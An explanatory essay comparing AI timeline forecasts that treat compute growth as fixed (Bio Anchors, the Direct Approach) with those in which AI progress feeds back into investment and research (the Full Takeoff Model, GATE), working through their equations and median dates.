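# Threshold-crossing and feedback models of AI timelines

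## Two ways to build an AI timeline model

An AI timeline model estimates a date, or a range of dates, for when AI will reach a level of ability it does not yet have. Many of the best-known models start from computing power. They are based on the assumption that AI systems get more capable as developers train them with more computation and better algorithms, and they estimate when the largest training effort will be big enough to reach a chosen milestone.

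Models with this common starting point give median dates (even odds of arrival before and after) from the late 2020s to the 2050s. Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, is near the late end. It estimated how much computation advanced AI would take by comparing it with biology, above all the human brain. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives a median of 2053 for Bio Anchors and 2043 for the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's extension of Bio Anchors. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who maintain the AI Futures Model, gives earlier dates. Their medians for an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company were November 2027, January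 2029 and January 2030.

Such a spread could arise because the forecasters chose different numbers, such as a larger requirement or faster growth, or because they built models with different structures. In a threshold-crossing model, the forecaster sets the growth of computing power and algorithms, and AI arrives when they reach a fixed requirement. In a feedback model, AI progress changes the later growth of its own inputs, because better AI attracts money or helps with the research. Economists call a quantity exogenous if the modeller supplies it and endogenous if the model calculates it, so growth is exogenous in a threshold-crossing model and endogenous in a feedback model.

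### Effective compute

The unit of computation is the floating point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters using data, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations this takes. Running the trained system, called inference, takes more operations each time. The developer needs to train the system only once, because it can then be copied onto as many chips as are available to run it.

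*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark for how much computation money buys. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar. A billion dollars' worth of these chips would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Buildings, networking and electricity would cost extra.

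Better algorithms make each of those operations worth more. The estimates that *GATE*'s authors cite have the raw computation for a given benchmark score halving every 9 to 16 months. A developer whose new algorithm does with one operation what used to take two has, for forecasting purposes, doubled the budget. Effective compute is the measure that counts both kinds of gain:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

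Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. METR's model, for example, starts in January 2026 with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year and physical compute growing 2.6-fold. Their product therefore grows 13-fold a year, which in OOMs is 0.70 plus 0.41, or 1.11.

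Combining compute and algorithmic progress into one number is a large simplification. Davidson points out that it assumes some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that all later progress in algorithms only lowers that amount. *GATE* acknowledges that its measure leaves out data. It also acknowledges that a new design may make tasks possible that the old method could not do with any affordable amount of compute, which is hard to express as a reduction in the compute required. These weaknesses are a reason to doubt the dates from both threshold-crossing and feedback models, but not to prefer one structure to the other, because both share them.

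### Constant growth and growing growth

Let E₀ be the effective compute of today's largest training run, R the training requirement (the effective compute assumed sufficient for the milestone) and g the growth rate in OOMs per year. If g is constant, the number of years to arrival is

T = log₁₀(R / E₀) / g

Davidson uses this calculation to get a first estimate of a different interval, the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Davidson's best guess is that the distance is about 4 OOMs. Without help from AI, the average speed would be about 0.5 OOMs a year, so the crossing would take about eight years.

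Growth in a threshold-crossing model does not have to be constant. In that same estimate, it falls from about 0.7 OOMs a year to about 0.4, because the largest training run cannot keep increasing its share of the world's AI chips forever. The model is still threshold-crossing because the path would be the same if the AI were useless. Davidson illustrates this by imagining that developers keep scaling up but only ever use the results for demos.

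In a feedback model, usefulness changes the path. The growth rate at any moment is

growth = g × m(E)

where m is a factor that equals 1 when AI contributes nothing and rises as effective compute, and capability with it, goes up. Each small step towards the requirement now takes 1/m of the time it would have taken, and the arrival time is the sum of all these shortened steps.

How much time this saves depends heavily on when m starts to rise. Suppose the requirement is 6 OOMs away and g is 0.5 OOMs a year, so the threshold-crossing model gives 12 years. If m rises linearly over those 6 OOMs, from 1 to 4, AI arrives in about five and a half years. If m stays at 1 for the first 4 OOMs and then rises linearly to 4 over the last 2, AI arrives in nearly ten years. The second case saves only about two years, even though AI quadruples the pace by the end in both, because eight years pass before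 m starts to rise.

There is now a rough estimate of the current value of m at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They report that METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow that range.

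The size of a speedup from AI depends on what is being measured. Suppose AI accelerates work on algorithms but does not affect spending or chip prices. To double the growth of effective compute, algorithms must then improve more than twice as fast as before, because the other sources of growth have not sped up. They must improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the original growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure in this range. The researchers must speed up much more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas and because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that they must speed up about tenfold. "AI has doubled the pace of progress" and "AI makes our researchers ten times faster" may therefore describe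 the same company in the same month, but only the first gives a value of m for effective compute.

### Investment feedback and research feedback

AI can raise growth in two ways. Under investment feedback, more capable AI attracts more money for chips, training runs and research. *GATE* models the full loop, in which AI takes over some tasks, the economy produces more, and the larger output both funds further investment in AI and makes it more worthwhile. Under research feedback, AI does part of the work of improving algorithms or chips, so the same budget yields faster progress.

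The two routes differ in speed. More spending on chips takes time to increase supply, because a new chip factory takes roughly two years to go from the start of construction to production. A better chip design only improves chips that haven't been made yet, while a better algorithm makes every chip already running more useful. A model with research feedback alone can therefore accelerate sharply while its hardware curve stays as the modeller set it.

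Two yes-or-no questions are enough to sort the main models:

| | No research feedback | Research feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No investment feedback** | Bio Anchors; Direct Approach | AI Futures Model; METR's simpler model |
| **Investment feedback** | *GATE* | Full Takeoff Model |

Epoch AI's Direct Approach derives the requirement from the measured performance of language models. Epoch AI's 2023 article *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* combines this approach with the assumption that growth in spending, hardware and algorithms will continue at roughly past rates. The article calls this assumption conservative because AI could speed up all three if it expands the economy. The Full Takeoff Model includes that possibility and also lets AI automate research on software and hardware.

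*GATE* is hard to classify. When AI makes the world richer in this model, research budgets grow, and algorithms and chips improve faster. But *GATE* models research as total spending and does not track how much of the work humans or AIs do, so it belongs in the investment row only.

METR notes that neither the AI Futures Model nor its own model tracks effects on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress. In METR's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, regardless of what the simulated AI can do by then. A modeller who expects an investment boom can draw a steeper compute curve by hand, but the boom is then an input, so switching off the feedback will not remove it.

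### The fixed-input test

A modeler can measure how a model's structure affects the predicted date by changing the structure, keeping the inputs and the milestone fixed, and comparing the dates. This is easiest in a model that lets the user turn feedback off.

Epoch AI tried this on the Full Takeoff Model. With the default settings, the model reaches full automation in about 2040. With the effects of partial automation disabled, it does so in 2053. Epoch AI disabled them by setting the effective FLOP gap to 1. This gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate 20% of them. At a ratio of 1, AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them in one step, so there is no partly capable AI to help along the way.

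The ten-year gap between Bio Anchors' 2053 and the Full Takeoff Model's 2043 is weaker evidence, because some of it comes from other changes to the model. Davidson kept the same distribution over training requirements, but the newer model also allows a higher maximum spend on the largest training run, and it allows automation to come sooner by using enormous amounts of computing power to run AI systems.

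Comparisons across the whole field are even looser because the models forecast different milestones. Some forecast transformative AI, which Epoch AI defines mainly by a jump in world output, while others forecast the automation of all cognitive work or of coding. Part of the gap between a 2028 median for coding and a 2053 median for transformative AI therefore reflects the difference in milestones rather than disagreement about how AI progresses.

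Even a clean test gives an answer that holds only for the inputs used. Take the earlier example, with a requirement 6 OOMs away and m rising steadily from 1 to 4, and run it at two growth rates:

| Years to arrival | g = 0.5 OOMs a year | g = 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold-crossing | 12 | 6 |
| Feedback | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Feedback brings the date forward by six and a half years in the slow column and a little over three in the fast one, although m follows the same path in both. If one forecaster assumes slow growth without feedback and another assumes fast growth with it, their dates are about nine years apart. Structure accounts for 70% of that gap if it is changed first, but 35% if the growth rate is changed first. Both calculations are correct, so any estimate of the years due to structure has to come with the inputs that produced it.

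## Dating AI from a fixed compute requirement

A threshold-crossing forecast starts with the compute required to train the AI. Nobody knows this number, so the modeller chooses a probability distribution for it, usually one that spans many orders of magnitude. The modeller then projects spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and multiplies them to get the effective compute a developer could afford in each year. The probability of AI by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that amount. For example, if a developer can afford 10³² FLOP of effective compute in 2040, and the modeller assigns a 40% probability to 10³² FLOP or less being enough, the forecast for 2040 is 40%.

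This method estimates when someone could first pay for the training run. The AI might come later if the developer lacks data or suitable training tasks, or sooner if someone finds a cheaper way to build it.

### Bio Anchors: a requirement taken from biology

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. TAI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used the human brain as the reference point because it shows that general intelligence is possible. The computation that "trained" the brain could be counted over one person's childhood or over the whole evolution of nervous systems, and these totals differ enormously, so Cotra spread the probability over six estimates, called anchors.

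Three of them, with 65% of the weight between them, assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and F is ten times that, to allow for designs less efficient than evolution's. If the ratio of computation to parameters is the same as in existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. D is the number of data points needed to train it, which grows as the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8.

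H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but a model that learns to master new skills over several months may need months of experience for a single data point. Cotra thought that anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. H multiplies the other factors in the compute requirement, so a horizon ten times longer requires ten times as much compute.

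| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
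| Long horizon | Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's, and the medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10²⁴ operations. The lifetime median includes a large upward adjustment to this figure because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and AI systems need far more examples than people do.

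Cotra also used the absence of transformative AI as evidence about the compute requirement. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II model, with about 10²³ FLOP at a cost of around $1 million. If that were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one. If the requirement is above all the anchors, Cotra assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

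The weakest part is probably the horizon length. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later investigation at Epoch AI, tentatively concluded that forecasters cannot use the horizon length in practice to estimate the requirement. It is hard to measure, and developers can save compute with methods such as curriculum learning, in which a model practises on easier tasks first. If that is right, 75% of the weight (the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor) depends on a number that forecasters cannot reliably measure.

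### From the requirement to the 2050s

Cotra put much less work into the growth curves than into the requirement. They are simple:

- The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025. The cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country, which grows by 3% a year. Cotra based this ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after about 6 OOMs.
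- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years for most anchors, up to a limit that depends on the anchor. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed a halving every 3.5 years and about 2 OOMs of total improvement.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how spending, hardware and algorithms combine. In 2025 a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, they are four times as efficient as in 2020, so $1 billion buys 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. The requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is 7.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) higher. Spending contributes 0.15 OOMs a year, and hardware and algorithms contribute 0.12 each, for a total of 0.39. At that rate the crossing would take a little under 19 years, but spending reaches its ceiling after about 17 and grows slowly from then on, which puts the crossing at about 2044.

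This version ignores the limits on hardware and algorithms. In Cotra's full model, progress slows gradually as it nears those limits, so the dates are later. Across all the anchors, the full model gives about an 8% chance that someone can afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

Sources give several nearby years as the median of Bio Anchors. The model's output is 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision, after guessing that the reasons to expect an earlier or later date roughly cancelled out. Davidson's comparison with the Full Takeoff Model uses 2053. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives about a 50% chance by 2055. These differences are tiny compared with the model's uncertainty. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects Cotra's alternative settings, under which the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% on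 conservative assumptions, 18% on the best guess and 45% on aggressive ones.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* mainly objects that the report uses point estimates for the growth inputs, so uncertainty about them does not widen the final distribution. Almost all of the spread comes from uncertainty about the compute requirement.

### The Direct Approach: a requirement taken from text

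In 2023 Epoch AI published a threshold-crossing forecast that does not use the brain at all. Its Direct Approach starts from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts how a language model's errors shrink as training grows:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters, and D is now the number of tokens in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is not fully predictable.

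The remainder, L − E, also measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from a person's. Each token gives the judge L − E of evidence on average, so if training halves L − E, the judge needs to read twice as much to be equally sure. If a judge would have to read more than a whole scientific paper to tell the model from a human expert, the model can, for practical purposes, write scientific papers. Epoch AI expects AI that does science cheaply to be transformative. An internal poll gave an 80% confidence interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the necessary length.

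Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, so the model includes a slowdown factor, which is the ratio of the two amounts. Its median is 53.1. If a person needs 21,000 tokens, near the middle of the polled range, the ideal judge needs about 400. A larger slowdown lowers the compute requirement, because a less perfect AI is enough to fool people.

Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter. With the central exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) and the best split between parameters and data, L − E is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, so making it ten times smaller takes about 6.5 OOMs more compute. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown were 9.84 and 290. Moving from the median to 290 lowers the requirement by nearly 5 OOMs, and moving to 9.84 raises it by about as much. Epoch AI used measurements of language models instead of an analogy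 with the brain, but it still had to guess the slowdown, and the range between these percentiles changes the requirement by close to the 9 OOMs that separate the shortest and longest horizons in Bio Anchors.

The resulting distribution is a soft upper bound on the compute required. It is an upper bound because a model that can pass for an expert over the length of a paper is able enough to do the work, but automating good reasoning may take less compute than learning to imitate it token by token. It is soft because it depends on the parameter values and on the assumption that the scaling law holds far outside the range of the original data. To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by 5/7, a factor also chosen by judgement, so that a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰.

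The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP comes from the largest training run in 2023, which was roughly that size and had not produced transformative AI. Epoch AI used this fact much as Cotra had used AlphaStar, but updated gradually instead of applying a cut-off. Each year that developers spend at a given scale without reaching transformative AI makes a requirement near that scale less likely. Epoch AI counted eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵.

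The model assumes much faster growth than Cotra's. Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and rises by 146% to 246% a year, until it approaches a ceiling somewhere between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output. That is initially 0.39 to 0.54 OOMs a year, so spending alone grows at least as fast as all three factors together in the Bio Anchors example. Algorithmic efficiency grows at 0.4 OOMs a year, the rate for computer vision, multiplied by a guess at how well that rate carries over to transformative models. Hardware follows the trend in leading chips, plus gains from designing chips specifically for AI. The model runs the projection many times, each time with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs.

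The median arrival date is 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. This threshold-crossing model has no feedback, yet its median is earlier than the Full Takeoff Model's 2043, so readers cannot infer a model's structure from an early date alone.

### Where the projections ignore AI progress

In Epoch AI's specification, transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

A × I × F > T

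where A is now algorithmic efficiency, I is investment in the training run, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement. To find the missing feedback, one only has to look at how the left-hand side grows. Before the ceiling slows it, next year's spending is this year's multiplied by a constant. Algorithmic efficiency depends on the number of years since 2022, and FLOP per dollar also follows its own trend. None of the three depends on the product A × I × F, which is the model's only measure of how capable AI has become. World output, which limits spending, grows at around 1.9% a year even when AI is on the verge of doing science as well as an expert.

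Bio Anchors has the same gap. If AI did half of all AI research in 2035, the model's compute requirement would still halve every two to three years and FLOP per dollar would still double every 2.5 years, so its arrival date would not change. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from that year, the medium-horizon crossing in the example above would come about two years sooner, ignoring any limit on algorithmic progress.

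Spending in Bio Anchors is easier to mistake for investment feedback, because it grows from $1 billion to several hundred billion dollars in under two decades. Cotra did expect AI to become valuable enough to justify such sums, but spending in the model follows the same path whether AI in 2039 earns trillions of dollars or nothing.

Leaving out feedback affects the late part of the distribution most. Epoch AI warns that extrapolative models like the Direct Approach may give too much probability to especially long timelines. In many of the simulated futures that reach the threshold after 2080, the requirement is very high or growth is slow, and AI spends decades just short of the threshold. The model assumes that this AI, though more capable than any earlier system, attracts no extra money and does no research. Adding feedback would shorten many of these timelines considerably and the fast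 ones by less.

### Imitating feedback with a lower threshold

A modeller can capture some of the effect of research feedback without changing the model's structure by choosing an easier milestone. Suppose that once AI can do most AI research, human researchers alone would still need ten years to reach transformative AI. If the AI makes research ten times faster, the remaining work takes one year. Research-automating AI then arrives only shortly before transformative AI, so the modeller can use the lower compute requirement for research-automating AI as the threshold.

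How well this works depends on when AI starts to help. In the previous section's example, the requirement was 6 OOMs away and growth without AI was 0.5 OOMs a year. At that rate, a lower threshold 4 OOMs away would be reached in eight years. If AI gives no help before that threshold and then gradually quadruples the pace, full arrival takes nearly ten years, so the eight-year estimate is too early. If AI helps increasingly from the start, full arrival takes about five and a half years, so the estimate is too late. The estimate is accurate only if the speed-up is small before the threshold and very large immediately after it.

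In August 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Cotra listed the reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 Cotra had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 Cotra thought it was enough to automate most of the work in machine learning research, because the resulting AI would soon make progress fast enough to automate the rest of science. Automating one field should be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model could be enough. Cotra also thought the model could learn AI research with shorter horizons, which lowers the compute requirement further.

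The revision also accounted for feedback more directly. Cotra expected profitable AI to attract more funding for hardware and software research than past trends implied, and expected AI to automate some of that research before becoming transformative. Cotra credited Davidson's work with developing this point.

Cotra's other reasons for the ten-year shift had nothing to do with feedback. Deep learning had continued to scale, some benchmarks had fallen faster than forecasters predicted, and the 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. At 0.39 OOMs a year, correcting that figure moves the date about two and a half years earlier. Cotra did not divide the shift among the reasons, and some smaller considerations pushed towards later dates, so it is unclear how many years came from feedback. But Cotra's 2040 reflects a different milestone as well as better inputs to Bio Anchors.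 Both that date and Davidson's 2043 already include feedback, so comparing them does not show that feedback makes no difference.

### The case for leaving feedback out

Threshold-crossing models have the advantage of simplicity. They need only a requirement and three growth curves, and people who disagree about almost everything else can enter their own numbers. A reader who replied to Cotra's 2020 post *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that the framework hardly assumes anything. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can enter a much higher requirement and let it fall as developers get better at gathering data. This is a fair reply to the objection that the model only works if compute is what matters. It is less convincing for feedback, because the user has to work out the acceleration outside the model and then enter the result.

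Each input is also easy to check separately. A forecasting tournament asked participants about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress proved too slow, and anyone can replace it without changing the other curves. A similar error in a feedback model is harder to isolate, because slower algorithmic progress delays useful AI, which delays the money and research help it would bring.

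The best-known defence of Bio Anchors comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts nearly all of the criticism. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, whereas Bio Anchors leaves out some plainly important factors. Karnofsky values it for showing which forecasts would be surprising. He argues that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone has argued are necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. He concluded that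 the chance of transformative AI was about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

Even without feedback, the model works fairly well as a bound on how late AI might arrive. If useful AI speeds up its own development, AI will arrive earlier than the model's date, and a claim like "probably by 2060" still holds. But in the model, developers double their spending every two years for nearly two decades, even if the AI they produce is disappointing. In reality, poor returns could cut spending below that path, and AI would then arrive later than the bound.

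The bound on how early transformative AI might arrive is much weaker. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 10% or more, and had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. But the same article describes an investment feedback loop, which Karnofsky took as a sign that Bio Anchors somewhat understates the case for 2036. A model without the loop can't be used to estimate the size of that understatement, so it gives no good reason to cap the probability at 50%. Forecasts from 2026 that put the automation of coding or AI research around 2030 make that cap look too low, even allowing for their easier milestones.

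Both models are now mainly of historical interest. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Bio Anchors was the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and was right about the importance of scaling, but a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Epoch AI turned off the interactive version of the Direct Approach in 2024 but left the code available. The requirement distribution from Bio Anchors, which Davidson reused, is still useful. The two projections without feedback are also useful as a baseline for measuring how many years a feedback loop saves.

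## Letting investment respond to AI progress

Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach fix the path of AI spending in advance. In models with investment feedback, spending depends on AI progress. When AI takes over more tasks, world output rises and investors expect larger profits from the next AI. Both increase investment in AI, so effective compute grows faster and the next AI arrives sooner.

The money available for AI is world output multiplied by the share that goes to AI. AI can raise either, but higher output adds surprisingly little investment until late in the process. In Davidson's example, AI lifts economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, so spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster, which adds less than 0.02 orders of magnitude a year.

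Faster economic growth adds more, but it comes too late to move the date much. In the Full Takeoff Model's simulations, the median doubling time of world output falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years with five years left and 2.4 years with two years left. These growth rates add about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.13 OOMs a year to effective compute. Davidson thinks even this growth is probably too fast, because the model has no delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

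The share of output going to AI can rise much sooner, because investors can act on expected profits. How a model sets this share therefore matters more than how it calculates economic growth.

### The Full Takeoff Model: spending by rule

Davidson did not try to work out what investors would choose. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows one set of growth rates until wake-up and another set afterwards. Wake-up comes when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. From then on:

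- The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run rises about threefold a year, until it levels off at around 10%.
- Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Davidson based this on the recent growth of chip revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory (a fab) and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.
- Inputs to hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, up to 1% of world output. One precedent was American defence and space research after the Second World War.
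- Inputs to software research grow by 25% a year instead of about 20%.

The cost of the largest training run rises to at most about 1% of world output, though most simulations reach full automation before it gets that high.

The threefold figure is uncertain, because Davidson also gives the rate as 72%, which is roughly a doubling each year since all the growth rates in the report are continuous. Davidson expected that by 2030 the share would still have 1 to 2 OOMs left to rise. That would take two to four years if the share triples annually and three to seven if it doubles.

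The rules have very different effects on timing. While the largest run's share of chips triples each year, spending on that run grows by almost 0.6 OOMs a year. Once the share levels off, spending grows only as fast as global chip spending, at 0.1 OOMs a year. Extra money for hardware research speeds up progress slowly, because progress in the model depends on cumulative spending. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Just after wake-up, FLOP per dollar therefore still takes about three years to double. Most of the early benefit of wake-up comes from putting more of the existing chips into one training run, which can only happen once.

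AI progress determines when wake-up happens, but after that it affects investment only slightly, through economic growth. If AI stalled just after wake-up, at 7% of tasks, spending would keep accelerating on the same schedule. The model also doesn't let investors pull back if AI companies fail to capture much of the value they create. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and calls the investment rules "hacky assumptions". Their advantage is that each is a single growth rate with a historical precedent, so a sceptic can easily replace it.

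### GATE: from money to automated tasks

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. The model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile instead of using the spending rules. Its three modules turn money into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output.

In the first module, money can buy chips, hardware research or software research. Both kinds of research follow the same equation:

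growth of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × ceiling factor

The constant θ makes the starting growth rate match today's. The exponent φ makes each improvement harder to find than the last, and the ceiling factor falls from 1 to 0 as the technology approaches its limit. By default, hardware can improve by another 5 OOMs and algorithms by another 4, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 12 OOMs possible for algorithms.

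The default λ is 0.14 for both kinds of research, which makes faster progress very expensive. A tenfold increase in the research budget raises the rate of progress by only 38%. Doubling the rate requires a budget about 140 times as large. For software research, which starts at $5 billion a year, that is about $700 billion a year.

The second module gives the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings it is approximately

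share automated = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.5) / 6

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for inference. The share stays at 10% until C reaches 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP and then rises by 15 percentage points with each OOM, reaching 100% at 10³⁶·⁵. Epoch AI took this training requirement from Bio Anchors. The starting 10% is the value at which the model reproduces today's spending on computing.

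GATE adjusts for inference because a model can often do harder tasks if it is given more computation to think with. In GATE, this extra computation can make up for as much as 2.5 OOMs of training, so a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough to automate everything. The largest run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 8.3 OOMs short of that.

Doing the work also takes compute. GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on each task by dividing the compute available for that task by the amount needed to match one human worker. This amount ranges from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest.

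The third module combines human and digital workers with ordinary capital:

output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

A is a constant, so technology outside AI does not improve. Labour is a combination of all tasks, in which plenty of one task cannot fully make up for a shortage of another:

labour = (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Here xᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. Suppose AI has automated half of all tasks and there are unlimited digital workers to do them. If all the displaced people move to the other half, then with capital held fixed, output rises to about three times its level without automation. It cannot rise further, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

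### How GATE decides what to invest

An imaginary social planner makes all the decisions. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the available compute between training and inference. The aim is to maximise the total of

(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

over all future years, where c is consumption per person and later years count for less. The discount rate is 5% a year. The default η is 1.45, so an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich, and the planner is reluctant to make people poorer today for the benefit of richer people later. The equations have no exact solution, so a computer starts with a guess at the whole plan and adjusts it repeatedly until it stops improving.

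The resulting investment is far larger than *GATE*'s starting figures for chips and research, which add up to about $300 billion, or 0.3% of world output. According to the model's launch article, the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives 24%, or $25 trillion for 2025.

The planner invests before AI earns money mainly because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that full automation would let AI capture much of that. If an extra $25 trillion of investment brought full automation forward from ten years away to nine, the gain would be worth about $32 trillion today at a 5% discount rate. This rough calculation leaves out η, which makes the investment less attractive.

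As a result, investment in GATE hardly responds to AI progress as it happens. The planner knows from the start how much compute each task will take to automate, so a successful new AI model is never a surprise. The share of output going to AI jumps by almost two orders of magnitude in the first year, before AI has produced much, and the money comes mainly out of ordinary investment. The planner is responding to what AI will do decades later, whereas investors in the Full Takeoff Model react to what it can already do.

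Unlike the planner, real investors do not know the future or coordinate their decisions. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called the planner a reasonable starting point. He also noted that if markets are sufficiently complete, competitive investors make the same choices as the planner, except where research helps or harms others. So the lack of coordination alone does not make the result wrong. But Golub thought these exceptions could have large effects on timelines and deserved much more study.

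Companies may invest too little in research because competitors copy the results, or too much because each hopes to win a monopoly. Golub adds that some of the harm AI companies risk causing would fall on others, so it isn't obvious that they do too little research from society's point of view.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for why nobody is investing $25 trillion a year, including fear of regulation or taxes, uncertainty about robots, and conformism. They say they cannot identify the main one, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap between modeled and actual investment is better evidence against the model's investment path. First-year spending is one of the model's few checkable outputs, and it is more than 50 times too high on GATE's own starting figures.

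### What it costs to build chips quickly

Spending 80 times as much on AI does not produce 80 times as many chips. *GATE* includes an adjustment cost, which makes each chip more expensive when the industry expands quickly. With the default values, the price rises by a factor of

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

where x is the year's new computing capacity divided by the existing capacity. If the world adds as much capacity in a year as it already has, x is 1 and each chip costs ten times the normal price. If it adds three times as much, each chip costs 100 times the normal price.

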